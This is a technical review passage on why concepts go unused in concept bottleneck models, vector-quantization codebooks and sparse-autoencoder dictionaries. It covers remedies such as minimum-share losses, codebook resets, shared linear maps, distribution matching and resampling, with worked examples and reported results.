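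But other extractors also reach zero. Suppose the extractor gives every even digit a 20% probability of each even value, and every odd digit a 20% probability of each odd value. All values are then used equally on average and every parity prediction is correct, yet the concepts don't distinguish a 2 from an 8. An extractor could also divide the even digits into five groups by slant. Every concept would then be alive, but none would stand for a digit.

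In experiments with CBNM, a small entropy penalty helped on addition, where the labels already require ten distinct concepts, but did little on parity, where they do not. On addition, removing the penalty lowered the concept score from 0.99 to 0.74 and raised collapse from 0.01 to 0.08. On parity, collapse was 0.66 with the penalty and 0.72 without it, a smaller difference than the variation between runs.

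In a further test on the parity task, neither reconstruction nor entropy maximization improved the match between concepts and digits. Contrastive learning, which trained the model to give similar concept outputs to an image and an altered copy of it and different outputs to different images, was the only remedy that used no concept labels and clearly reduced collapse. It kept more concepts in use but did not make them match the digits better.

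A more direct remedy is to also train on tasks that require the missing distinctions, such as predicting the sum as well as its parity. Bortolotti and colleagues show that, in theory, enough such tasks rule out merging, but they note that collecting them can be hard.

Another option is to find the concepts before training the classifier. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) first factorize the activations of a trained image network into concept directions, then fit a linear classifier to them. The labels do not affect the directions, so they cannot cause the directions to merge. On ImageNet, the classifier used an average of 2,999.5 of its 3,000 concepts per image, partly because each concept's input is a cosine similarity, which is almost never exactly zero.

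To make the decisions easier to read, Schrodi and colleagues added a gate that subtracts a learned threshold from each similarity and sets negative results to zero. The average number of concepts used per image fell to 21, while accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 79.0%. Different images can use different concepts, so the 2,979 left unused on an average image were not necessarily dead. The classifier also tended to rely too much on a single concept. Randomly switching off a fifth of the gate's outputs during training encouraged it to use more.

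### What BotCL's losses do to an absent concept

BotCL learns its concepts and its classifier together, so it needs other ways to keep the concepts useful. For each concept κ, it computes an attention map that marks where the concept appears in the image. It then sums the map and applies a function that keeps the result below 1. This gives the activation t_κ, which is near 0 if the concept is absent. A linear classifier takes only these activations as input. During training, BotCL also computes a concept feature v_κ, the sum of the image features weighted by the map.

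Two losses act on these features. Let H_κ be the set of features v_κ from images in a mini-batch (a small group of training images) on which t_κ is above its average for that batch. The consistency loss is

$$l_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\kappa}\sum_{v_\kappa,\,v'_\kappa \in H_\kappa}\frac{\text{sim}(v_\kappa, v'_\kappa)}{|H_\kappa|\,(|H_\kappa|-1)},$$

where sim is cosine similarity and k is the number of concepts. It rewards a concept for finding similar-looking things in different images. The distinctiveness loss is

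$$l_{\text{dis}} = \sum_{\kappa \neq \kappa'}\frac{\text{sim}(\bar v_\kappa, \bar v_{\kappa'})}{k(k-1)}, \qquad \bar v_\kappa = \sum_{v_\kappa \in H_\kappa} v_\kappa,$$

and penalizes different concepts for finding the same thing. Wang and colleagues leave a concept out of this second loss if no image in the mini-batch contains it. Some such exception is necessary, because an absent concept has no features to compare.

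Because of this exception, the distinctiveness loss does nothing to revive a dead concept, and can even fall when a concept dies. Suppose three concepts each have a similarity of 0.5 to the others. Counting each pair in both orders, the loss is 6 × 0.5 / 6 = 0.5. If one concept dies, only two terms remain but the divisor stays at 6, so the loss falls to about 0.17. The exception may rarely apply in practice, because even a very faint concept will be above its own average on some images. Another term in BotCL's loss pushes every activation toward 0 or 1, and a concept that is always at 0 satisfies it perfectly.

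The contrastive loss discourages dead concepts. It rescales each activation t to t̂ = 2t − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. A pair of images from different classes adds −log(1 − σ(t̂ · t̂′)) to the loss, where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This term is small when the two images have opposite concepts. A pair from the same class adds −log σ(t̂ · t̂′), which is small when the images share concepts.

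Take two images from different classes and a layer with four concepts:

| Concepts in use | First image t | Second image t′ | t̂ · t̂′ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −4 | 0.02 |
| Only the first two | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.69 |

A concept that is off in both images adds 1 to the product, just as a shared concept would. Two dead concepts therefore make the images look more alike and raise the loss from 0.02 to 0.69. The first row has no dead concepts, but its concepts form two pairs of duplicates. The loss also favors giving images in the same class the same concepts, so if the task were to label single digits as odd or even, the loss would push all the odd digits toward the same concepts.

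The BotCL paper shows the effect of changing the number of concepts, though its main text does not count unused ones. In a synthetic test, images contained combinations of 15 shapes, five of which determined the class. Accuracy was 83.5% with five concepts and 99.8% with 15, and the 15 concepts also covered the relevant shapes more completely. Five concepts were not enough for the five relevant shapes, partly because a learned concept usually covered several shapes.

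Training tended to fail on all datasets when the number of concepts was large. Wang and colleagues list the need to tune this number for each dataset as a limitation. Some live concepts are also not useful for classification. One concept in the bird model responded to feet, which most bird photographs show, and removing it did not change which images the model ranked as most similar to an example.

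### Giving every detector a minimum share

A more direct way to prevent dead concepts is to penalize any concept that responds to too few inputs. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) does this for a trained image network whose weights stay fixed. The method uses no labels, but a layer can still satisfy the main loss with most of its detectors unused, as it can when a task needs few concepts.

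The method rotates the network's feature space and attaches a detector to each new axis. At each position in the network's feature map, which the paper calls a pixel, detector i gives a confidence y_i between 0 and 1. A pixel belongs to a detector if this confidence is well above 0.5. Since a patch of an image usually shows only a few concepts, the sparsity loss rewards each pixel for having few strong detectors:

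$$L_s = \mathbb{E}_p\Big[-\sum_i q_{p,i}\log_2 q_{p,i}\Big], \qquad q_{p,i} = \frac{y_{p,i}}{\sum_j y_{p,j}}.$$

This sparsity loss depends only on the relative sizes of the confidences. If three detectors give a pixel the values 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss is about 0.57. Multiplying all three by 0.35 gives 0.315, 0.0175 and 0.0175, and the loss is still 0.57, although the pixel no longer belongs to any detector. A layer could therefore satisfy the sparsity loss even if none of its detectors responded confidently to any pixel. Doumanoglou and colleagues add a maximum activation loss, −Σ q log₂ y, to prevent this. In the example, it rises from 0.57 to 2.08 when the confidences shrink.

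Even with this addition, one detector could take every pixel and leave the rest with none. The inactive classifier loss deals with this case:

$$L_{ic} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\frac{1}{\nu_i}\,\text{ReLU}\big(\nu_i - \mathbb{E}_p[y_{p,i}^{\gamma}]\big)\Big].$$

Here ν_i is the minimum share of pixels for detector i. The exponent γ, set to 2.5, makes weak responses count for less: a confidence of 0.9 counts as 0.77, but one of 0.5 counts as only 0.18. The loss is 1 if no detector responds to anything, and a detector that meets its minimum adds nothing to the loss. Once all detectors have reached their minimums, this loss, unlike entropy maximization, does not push them toward equal activity.

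The designer chooses τ, the sum of all the minimums. With 512 detectors, τ = 0.7 and equal minimums, each detector needs 0.7/512 of the pixels, or about 1 in 730. The method can also divide the detectors into groups with different weights:

$$\nu_i = \frac{\omega_\mu\,\tau}{\sum_\mu \omega_\mu n_\mu},$$

where group μ has n_μ detectors and weight ω_μ. Four groups of 128 with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 have minimums ranging from about 1 pixel in 1,830 to 1 in 460.

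Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the loss on the networks ResNet18 and VGG16 by comparing the detectors with labeled regions of images. Their first score adds up the overlap between each detector's pixels and the region of its best-matching concept. The second counts each concept only once, so duplicate detectors do not raise it.

| Compared with the network's original axes | First score | Second score |
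|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 without the inactive classifier loss | much lower | slightly higher |
| ResNet18 with it | much higher | clearly higher |
| VGG16 without it | much lower | lower |
| VGG16 with it | much higher | about the same |

The loss clearly made the detectors match recognizable concepts better. The scores measure interpretability rather than activity, so they cannot be used to tell how many dead detectors the loss revived. The VGG16 results also suggest that the loss added duplicates, because the detectors matched concepts much better overall but covered about as many different concepts as the original axes. A detector can meet its minimum by taking over part of another detector's concept, much as a sparse autoencoder can split one concept among several units.

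### Making texts with the same label use different concepts

The inactive classifier loss counts responses over the whole dataset. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) instead examines which concepts the model uses for texts with the same label. The method adds a concept layer to each of several layers of a language model. The classifier's only input is these concepts. The version based on RoBERTa, an older language model, has 56 concepts in each of 12 layers, for a total of D = 672.

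Concept values here can be positive or negative, so the method measures use by their absolute size. For text i with concept values c_i, the usage vector and its average over the texts with label k are

$$u_i = \frac{|c_i|}{\sum_j |c_{i,j}| + \epsilon}, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{i \in B_k} u_i,$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and B_k is the set of texts with label k in the batch. An entropy floor penalizes a label whose texts all rely on the same few concepts:

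$$L_{\text{floor}} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\Big[\max\Big(0,\ \rho - \frac{H(\mu_k)}{\log D}\Big)\Big]^2.$$

K is the set of labels with enough examples in the batch. Once a label's normalized entropy reaches ρ, the penalty is zero. A usage-repulsion term then compares pairs of texts with the same label:

$$L_{\text{rep}} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\frac{1}{|P_k|}\sum_{(i,j) \in P_k}\big[\max(0,\ \cos(u_i,u_j) - m)\big]^2,$$

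where P_k is the set of pairs and m is the similarity allowed without a penalty. If two sports articles both rely entirely on one concept, their cosine similarity is 1. With m = 0.35, the penalty for the pair is 0.65², or about 0.42. If they rely on two different concepts, it is zero. The full version also penalizes similarity between the averages of different labels.

BotCL's contrastive loss does the reverse by rewarding the model when images with the same label share concepts. Shared concepts make a class easier to describe, but they can hide differences that a reader might want to see, such as whether a sports article is about football or tennis. The better approach depends on how much the examples within each label vary.

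Ranjbar and colleagues kept the usage penalty for two of their four tasks, based on validation results:

| Task | Usage penalty in the final model | Allowed similarity m |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (four labels) | Entropy floor and repulsion | 0.35 |
| Toxic comments | Repulsion within each label only | 0.25 |
| Emotions (28 labels) | None | – |
| Missing verbs (full vocabulary) | None | – |

Ranjbar and colleagues give their detailed comparison for emotions, where the penalty did not help. It lowered macro-F1, the average score over the labels, from 0.453 to 0.442, though this difference is about the size of the variation between runs. It also made concept use less even, with the ten most used concepts accounting for 16.2% of the total instead of 13.0%. This may be because two texts can avoid overlapping more easily if each relies on only a few concepts. The researchers suggest that the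 penalty fits this task poorly because related emotions share evidence. In the verb task, choosing among all the words in the vocabulary draws on many concepts at once.

The evidence that the penalty helped on the other two tasks is less direct. On news topics, the full model was 94.4% accurate, compared with 94.1% for a version without any of the concept losses, and its concepts were much less correlated with one another. But the two models differ in several losses, so these improvements may not be due to the usage penalty. On toxic comments, ten concepts still accounted for 96% of usage with the penalty.

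### Rare concepts and even use

Even use is a sensible target for handwritten digits because the ten digits are about equally common in the dataset, but most real concepts are not so evenly distributed. If a yes-or-no concept is present in 1% of inputs, a detector that is always right has a normalized entropy of only 0.08, so its entropy loss is 0.92. The detector could lower this loss to zero by firing on half of all inputs, but it would then be wrong on at least 49% of them.

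Yet if nothing pushes a model to use rare concepts, it may neglect rare labels, because they contribute little to the task loss. In the emotion dataset, grief applies to 6 of 5,427 test texts. The concept model of Ranjbar and colleagues scored 0.124 lower on average than ordinary RoBERTa on labels with fewer than 100 test examples, but only 0.029 lower on labels with at least 500. The usage penalty was off, so it cannot have caused this gap. Scores for the rarest labels are unreliable, but the pattern suggests that a limited set of concepts covers common labels before rare ones.

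A minimum share suits concepts of unequal frequency better than an entropy target does, provided the minimum is low enough. A minimum of 1 pixel in 730 would still penalize an accurate detector of a rarer concept, and the detector could avoid the penalty by responding to unrelated pixels. Doumanoglou and colleagues set different minimums for different groups of detectors, which allows for some rare concepts without requiring the designer to know in advance which detectors will learn them. In their tests, though, using two or four groups instead of one made little difference to the interpretability scores. Even with four groups, the highest minimum was only four times the lowest, and the frequencies of real concepts are likely to span a much wider range.

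## Codebooks in which each input picks its nearest vector

A classifier can leave concepts unused because its task does not need them. In a codebook, concepts can die even when the model would do better with them, because training updates each one using only the inputs that pick it.

Vector quantization replaces a continuous vector with the nearest entry in a finite list of vectors, called the codebook. Each codebook vector is one concept. In an image model, an encoder network turns a picture into a grid of vectors, the model replaces each one with its nearest codebook vector, and a decoder network reconstructs the picture from those codebook vectors alone. The picture can then be written as a sequence of index numbers, which another model can learn to generate as if it were text.

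A larger codebook should allow finer descriptions, but most of the added vectors tend to go unused, a failure known as codebook collapse. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer* that Chameleon, a model for text and images, has only about 8,000 codebook vectors, compared with about 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary of the language model LLaMA3.

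### Codebooks inside a transformer

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, added codebooks to transformers, the networks behind current language models, to make the networks' internal states readable. They placed the codebooks after a trained network's attention heads, its feedforward blocks or both, then trained the whole network further. Each codebook replaces the incoming activation vector with the sum of the k codebook vectors that have the highest cosine similarity to it. With k = 1, the state at that point is a single codebook vector, and a reader can look up which inputs pick it.

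One test used a small transformer trained on random walks among 100 numbered states, written as digits, so the right concepts were known in advance. Codebook vectors that responded to a particular state identified it with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing one state's vectors with another's shifted the network's predictions almost entirely to the second state.

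The network had four layers with five codebooks each, and each codebook had 10,000 vectors. Over 10,240 sequences of 128 digits, 13,855 of the 200,000 vectors were active, so about 93% were dead. The number of active vectors per codebook ranged from 11 to 3,071.

Some vectors are dead because the codebooks have more than the trained network needs. The codebook with 11 active vectors, for example, follows the first feedforward block, where each vector responds to one digit, and there are only ten digits. But Tamkin and colleagues found that networks that started with fewer vectors ended up less accurate, which suggests that the spare vectors help during training even if they are dead by the end.

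### How a vector drops out of use

Let z be an encoder output and c_k the codebook vector nearest to it. The usual loss for an image x is

$$L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lVert \text{sg}(z)-c_k\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\lVert z-\text{sg}(c_k)\rVert_2^2,$$

where x̂ is the redrawn image, β is a weight, and sg (stop-gradient) tells training to treat a quantity as a constant. The second term moves the picked vector toward the output, and the third moves the output toward the picked vector. Picking the nearest vector is a jump with no useful gradient, so training copies the gradient at c_k back to z, a shortcut called the straight-through estimator. No other codebook vector appears in the loss, so none of the others moves.

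Collapse then proceeds in steps:

1. Each encoder output picks its nearest vector.
2. The picked vectors move toward their outputs, and the rest stay where they are.
3. The encoder's weights change too. All inputs share these weights, so the outputs move even for inputs outside the current batch.
4. Some outputs are now closer to a different vector. A vector that has lost all its outputs stops moving.
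5. The remaining vectors follow the outputs, and the abandoned one falls further behind.

For example, suppose three inputs have encoder outputs at −3, 0 and 3 in one dimension, and the codebook vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ start at those same points. Each training update shifts all outputs by 2 and then moves each picked vector halfway to the average of the outputs that picked it.

| | Encoder outputs | Vectors they pick | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |
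|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −3, 0, 3 | v₁, v₂, v₃ | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Update 1 | −1, 2, 5 | v₂, v₃, v₃ | −3 | −0.5 | 3.25 |
| Update 2 | 1, 4, 7 | v₂, v₃, v₃ | −3 | 0.25 | 4.375 |

The first shift brings the output that belonged to v₁ closer to v₂, and v₁ never moves again. Even if the encoder stopped changing at this point, v₂ would settle at 1 and v₃ at 5.5, halfway between the two outputs assigned to it, while v₁ stayed at −3. The average squared error would remain at 1.5, although three vectors could represent three outputs perfectly. If the outputs shifted more slowly, by only 0.5 per update, each vector would trail its output by less than 1, and all three would stay in use.

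Zhu and colleagues compare the result to a cocoon, in which the picked vectors and the encoder outputs keep pulling each other closer while the rest of the codebook is left outside. This happens because only the picked vector learns from each input, a rule also used in the competitive learning networks of the 1980s. In *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2023) trace one remedy, picking vectors partly at random, to work by Kohonen in 1990.

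### A bad starting position or a moving encoder

Researchers disagree about why some vectors go unused. Fang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the distributions of codebook vectors and encoder outputs. In the one-dimensional example, if the outputs had started at 4, 5 and 6, v₃ would have been the nearest vector to all three, and v₁ and v₂ would have been dead without the encoder moving.

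Their simplest experiment involved no training. They scattered outputs evenly over one disk and codebook vectors over another of the same size, then assigned each output to its nearest vector. As the disks moved from far apart to fully overlapping, the share of vectors in use rose from 2% to 100% and the average squared error fell from 1.19 to 0.05. They also tried disks with the same center but different sizes. When the codebook's disk was much too large, only 45.3% of the vectors were in use because many lay where there were no outputs. Usage was 93.3% when the codebook's disk was much too small, but the error was 0.36 because outputs near the edge had no vector close by.

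They then trained codebooks on outputs from a fixed bell-shaped distribution. Existing methods did well when the codebook started in the same place as the outputs and poorly when it started far away.

The rival explanation is that the encoder's outputs keep shifting during training. Huh and colleagues trained an image classifier with a codebook initialized by k-means, a clustering method that places the vectors among the encoder's outputs. The vectors therefore matched the outputs well at the start, but after several training steps more than 95% of them had no outputs assigned to them. The loss after a k-means start is not always so severe. In a comparison of codebooks with 1,024 vectors on the same task, 81.4% of the vectors were active with a k-means start and 6.8% with a random one.

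Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, call changes in the encoder during training the fundamental cause of unused vectors. They argue that updating the encoder on one input changes its weights by Δθ, which moves the output for another input x₂ by roughly J(x₂)Δθ, where J measures how sensitive that output is to the weights. The vector that x₂ used to pick has not moved, so x₂ may now pick a different one. In a toy demonstration, 1,500 points drifted across a plane, and 16 vectors trained by the usual moving-average rule failed to keep up.

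Lu and colleagues also predicted that larger batches would reduce collapse, because more vectors get an update at each step. Larger batches did improve the reconstructed images, but the test didn't measure codebook usage, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

A moving encoder is enough to cause collapse, but collapse can also happen when the encoder is fixed. Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, compared codebooks attached to a trained, frozen image encoder. Under standard training, the codebook used only 0.2% of its 65,536 vectors. The two explanations, poor starting positions and a moving encoder, are best read as two ways that vectors end up where no encoder output will pick them. Good starting positions prevent the first, but only a method that works throughout training can prevent the second.

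### Resetting unused vectors

The most direct repair is to move a dead vector to a place where there is data. Katraouras and Rafailidis (2026), in *Memory Bank Compression for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models*, use a codebook of 512 vectors to compress documents that a language model will need later. For each vector j they keep a moving average of its use:

$$u_j \leftarrow \gamma\,u_j + (1-\gamma)\,n_j,$$

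where n_j is the number of outputs in the current batch that picked vector j. If u_j falls below a threshold ε, an encoder output drawn at random from the batch replaces the vector, and u_j is set to the average over all vectors so that the newcomer does not immediately count as dead. With their settings, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, and a batch of 64, a vector of average use would have to go unpicked for about 710 batches before a reset.

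In the one-dimensional example, a reset might move v₁ from −3 to 7. Each of the three outputs would then have a different nearest vector, and the error could fall to zero. Sparse autoencoders use a similar method, called resampling.

Without resets, the effective number of vectors in use fell to between 12 and 24, depending on the language model. With resets, it stayed between 57 and 66 for the two smaller models and above 90 or 100 for the two larger ones, still a small part of the 512 available. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of resets, because Katraouras and Rafailidis calculate the effective number from u_j, which a reset raises before any output has picked the new vector.

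Huh and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which they replaced any vector that had gone unused for 20 training steps. With a random start, this raised the share of active vectors from 6.8% to 99.9% and the classifier's accuracy from 59.3% to 68.6%. With a k-means start, it raised accuracy from 67.0% to 69.3%. Rerunning k-means on the whole codebook every epoch also kept about 99% of the vectors active, but accuracy with the same k-means start was only 63.7%. Replacing only unused vectors leaves the working ones unchanged, whereas repeated k-means replaces those too, so the rest of the network has to readjust each time.

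As Huh and colleagues note, resetting unused vectors doesn't address why they fall out of use. It also requires choosing how long a vector can go unused before resetting it. *Soft Convex Quantization* (2023) avoids that choice by representing each output as a weighted average of several codebook vectors, which lets the training signal reach the whole codebook. The drawback for a concept layer is that an input no longer picks out a single concept.

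### Moving the whole codebook together

Another approach is to tie the vectors together so that none stays in place while the others move. Huh and colleagues did this by giving all vectors a shared scale and shift. In the one-dimensional example, a shift of 4 would move −3, 0 and 3 exactly to the final outputs of 1, 4 and 7.

SimVQ, the method of Zhu and colleagues, uses a shared linear map instead. Each codebook vector is q_jW, where the q_j are random vectors that never change and W is a square matrix that training adjusts. When an output z picks vector k, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves every vector j by

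$$\Delta(q_jW) = 2\eta\,(q_j\cdot q_k)\,(z - q_kW).$$

The picked vector moves toward z. Any other vector moves the same way if q_j and q_k point in similar directions, and the opposite way if they point in opposite directions. Unpicked vectors therefore keep moving, though not always toward the data.

Zhu and colleagues illustrated this with ten vectors and two target points in a plane. Ordinary training moved only the two nearest vectors, while training W moved all ten. When they trained the q_j as well as W, most vectors again stayed in place, because changing the q_j of the picked vectors was enough to reduce the loss and W hardly changed. The method therefore works only if the random vectors q_j stay fixed.

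Lu and colleagues object that a linear map limits where the vectors can go. In one dimension, W is a single number w, so the example codebook can only become −3w, 0 and 3w. No choice of w fits outputs at 1, 4 and 7. They propose two alternatives, both designed for an encoder that changes during training.

Their first method, NS-VQ (non-stationary vector quantization), lets every output also attract the vectors that it did not pick. The pull on vector j is

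$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert z-c_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\,(z-c_j),$$

which is meant to estimate how far the outputs around c_j have drifted. The width 2σ² starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth after each epoch. At a distance of 1, the exponential factor is initially 0.37. At a distance of 4, which separates v₁ from its nearest output at the end of the example, it is about 0.0000001. The method can thus keep a vector from being left behind but can do little for one that is already far away.

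TransVQ replaces SimVQ's linear map with a small transformer that maps the fixed vectors to the codebook. Changing the transformer's weights moves all the codebook vectors, with fewer limits on their arrangement than a linear map imposes. TransVQ needs more computation than NS-VQ but less tuning.

Lu and colleagues tested these methods on photographs of faces. The table gives results for their largest codebook, with 8,912 vectors of either 3 or 64 numbers each. The score rFID compares statistics of the reconstructed images with those of the originals, and lower is better.

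| Method | Usage, 3 numbers | rFID | Usage, 64 numbers | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-FC | 34% | 17.57 | 0% (rounded) | 26.00 |
| VQVAE2 | 60% | 24.24 | 28% | 25.87 |
| VQGAN-EMA (moving average) | 100% | 17.93 | 100% | 19.39 |
| SimVQ | 100% | 21.69 | 100% | 14.37 |
| NS-VQ | 100% | 16.89 | 100% | 14.01 |
| TransVQ | 100% | 17.35 | 100% | 13.70 |

The older method VQGAN-FC works better with short vectors, so many designers shortened theirs, which limits what each vector can express. The methods that move the whole codebook do better with long vectors. SimVQ does poorly with short ones, which fits the objection to linear maps, because a 3-by-3 matrix has only nine adjustable numbers to arrange 8,912 vectors. With 64 numbers per vector, SimVQ comes close to the two newer methods.

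### Matching the distributions

Fang and colleagues attack the mismatch itself by adding a loss that compares the codebook as a whole with the encoder outputs as a whole. They had introduced the idea in *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025). The loss treats both sets as bell-shaped distributions and measures the Wasserstein distance between them, roughly the effort of moving one distribution onto the other. In one dimension it is

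$$L_W = \sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2},$$

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the outputs, and μ₂ and σ₂ those of the codebook. The general version uses mean vectors and covariance matrices. Dead vectors count toward μ₂ and σ₂ as much as live ones, so this loss gives them a gradient even though no output picks them. In the example, the outputs end with a mean of 4 and the codebook with a mean of about 0.5, so the loss pulls v₁ to the right. The gradient goes only to the codebook, which leaves the encoder free to produce whatever outputs suit the images.

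On ImageNet, the method kept every vector in use at all three codebook sizes:

| Codebook size | Usage, standard training | Reconstruction loss | Usage, with matching | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2.5% | 0.0294 | 100% | 0.0242 |
| 50,000 | 0.9% | 0.0295 | 100% | 0.0230 |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 0.0295 | 100% | 0.0223 |

Standard training used roughly 400 vectors whatever the size of the codebook, so enlarging it did not help. With matching, each enlargement improved the images. Matching slowed training only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.77 seconds per pass with the largest codebook, while the online method, which relocates little-used vectors, took more than 10 seconds.

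Distributions with the same mean and covariance can still differ in shape, so matching only those two could fail when the outputs form several separate clusters. Fang and colleagues therefore also tried a distance that assumes no particular shape. It performed about equally well, and they found that the outputs of their image encoders were close to bell-shaped.

### Fixed grids

Some methods use a fixed codebook, so its vectors can't be left behind as the encoder's outputs change during training. Finite scalar quantization (FSQ) rounds each number in the encoder's output to one of a few fixed levels. With three numbers and five levels each, the codebook is a grid of 5³ = 125 points. Lookup-free quantization (LFQ) allows only two values per number, and binary spherical quantization (BSQ) does the same after scaling each output to a fixed length.

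Grid points can still go unused if no output falls near them. In the comparison by Fang, Mou and colleagues, which gave each method 65,536 possible codes and the same fixed encoder, FSQ and BSQ used every code, but LFQ used only 29.8%. The best grid also represented the outputs less accurately than the best learned codebook, with an average squared error of 0.231 compared with 0.201. A learned codebook can put its points where the outputs are, while a grid spreads them evenly in every direction. The fixed encoder may have put the grids at a disadvantage, since an encoder trained with a grid can learn to spread its outputs over it.

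### Full usage and reconstruction

Fang, Mou and colleagues prove that a codebook with the lowest possible error uses all its vectors, provided the outputs are too varied for fewer vectors to represent them perfectly. If a vector is idle, some other vector must represent outputs that differ from one another. Splitting that group in two and using the idle vector to represent one of the parts lowers the error, so the original codebook did not have the lowest possible error.

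Using every vector does not guarantee zero error. For outputs at 1, 4 and 7, the vectors 0, 4 and 8 are all in use, but the error is not zero. In Lu and colleagues' tests with only 64 long vectors, the moving-average method used all of them but had a much worse rFID (159.21) than VQGAN-FC (24.41), which used 66%.

Fang, Mou and colleagues compared 13 methods and found that ranking them by average squared error gave almost the same order as ranking them by image quality, with a rank correlation of 0.996 between error and rFID. The correlation between usage and rFID was −0.540, so higher usage was only loosely associated with better images. For example, a moving-average codebook with 65.5% usage gave better images than FSQ with 100%. Low error also helps training, because the straight-through estimator copies a gradient from the picked vector to the encoder's output, and the copy is more accurate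 when the vector and the output are close.

All of these comparisons are based on images or classification accuracy, but a codebook meant for people to read may need a different standard. If Tamkin and colleagues' network used every concept in its codebook for the ten digits, each digit would be divided among about a thousand concepts.

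## Anthropic's first dictionaries for language models, 2023 to 2024

Two of the remedies for codebooks, moving unused vectors to where the data are and giving them their own loss, have close equivalents for sparse autoencoders. Anthropic tried both on dictionaries for language models, but by April 2024 it had replaced them with a training recipe that left few concepts dead. A month later it published a dictionary in which about two thirds of the concepts were dead.

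### A one-layer language model

Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, in which an attention block feeds a feedforward (MLP) block of 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, and then trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from these neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 concepts, the same as the number of neurons, to 131,072.

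The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 concepts. Of these, 168 (4.1%) fired on none of 100 million tokens, and another 292 (7.1%) fired on fewer than 1 token in a million. The analysis left out both groups and covered the remaining 3,636 concepts.

When a reconstruction from the 4,096-concept dictionary replaced the neurons' activations, the language model kept 79% of the benefit that the MLP block brings to its predictions. With the 131,072-concept dictionary, it kept 94.5%. Larger dictionaries also contained rarer concepts that the smaller ones lacked. But in very large dictionaries, most concepts almost never fired.

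### Resampling

Resampling gives dead concepts new weights, copied from inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. The procedure has six steps:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the concepts that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the loss L(x) on a random set of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each input a probability of selection proportional to L(x)².
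4. For each dead concept, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length 1, and make it the concept's decoder column.
5. Scale the same input to 0.2 times the average length of the live concepts' encoder rows, and make it the dead concept's encoder row. Set the concept's entry in b_enc to zero.
6. Reset the optimizer's stored values for every weight and bias that has changed.

Squaring the loss makes the inputs with the highest losses more likely to be picked. If three inputs have losses of 1, 2 and 10, the third has a 95% chance of being picked (100 out of 105). Without squaring, its chance would be 77%.

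The new weights restore the missing gradient. The encoder row now points along a real input, so the concept should fire on that input and others like it. Training then changes its output according to −2v·(x − x̂) + λ, the first factor of the gradient described earlier. Training strengthens the concept if the reconstruction error has a component along v larger than λ/2, which is likely for an input with a large error.

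The short encoder row makes the new concept fire only weakly at first, so that it does not disturb the live ones. The last step is needed because the optimizer, Adam, adjusts weights using running averages of past gradients. Without this step, averages computed for the old weights would affect the new ones.

Bricken and colleagues found that resampling lowered the loss, produced more concepts that looked interpretable, and worked better than giving dead concepts fresh random weights. But they describe the evidence for their training choices as partly anecdotal. Each round of resampling also made the loss jump, and resampling too often made training diverge. Two dead concepts can also be assigned the same input and start as exact duplicates.

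All four rounds took place in the first 100,000 of the million training steps. A concept that died later could come back only if changes in the shared bias b revived it. Longer training also killed more of the barely active concepts. This raised the dead count but lost little, since those concepts had done almost nothing.

### Dead concepts without a sparsity penalty

The L1 penalty is probably not the only cause of these deaths, since Cunningham and colleagues found many dead concepts in dictionaries for MLP layers even with the penalty set to zero. They counted a concept as active if it fired more than 10 times on 10 million inputs. In a dictionary with twice as many concepts as neurons, fewer than half might fire often enough for an automatic interpretability test. Fewer concepts died in the early layers and in the residual stream, the running total to which each transformer block adds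 its output. With suitable settings, dictionaries for the residual stream could have at least four times as many concepts as the activations had entries before any concepts died.

Cunningham and colleagues attribute the dead concepts to the shape of the data. An MLP neuron's output passes through a function that removes most negative values, so the activation vectors occupy only a small part of the space. In two dimensions, suppose both entries of every activation vector are zero or positive. With no bias, an encoder row such as (−1, −0.5) then gives every input a score of zero or less. The same is true of any row whose entries are both negative, which covers a quarter of all possible directions. A concept that starts with such a row is dead from the first step, regardless of the penalty.

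The autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues subtracts the vector b before encoding. This vector starts at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors. The shifted inputs then lie on all sides of zero, much as after the mean-centering that other researchers later used on models with large constant offsets. This may help explain why only 4% of the concepts in the 4,096-concept dictionary were dead, but that dictionary was also trained with resampling, separate encoder and decoder matrices, and over a hundred times as much data. Cunningham and colleagues found that separate matrices kept more MLP concepts active.

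### The ultra-low-frequency cluster

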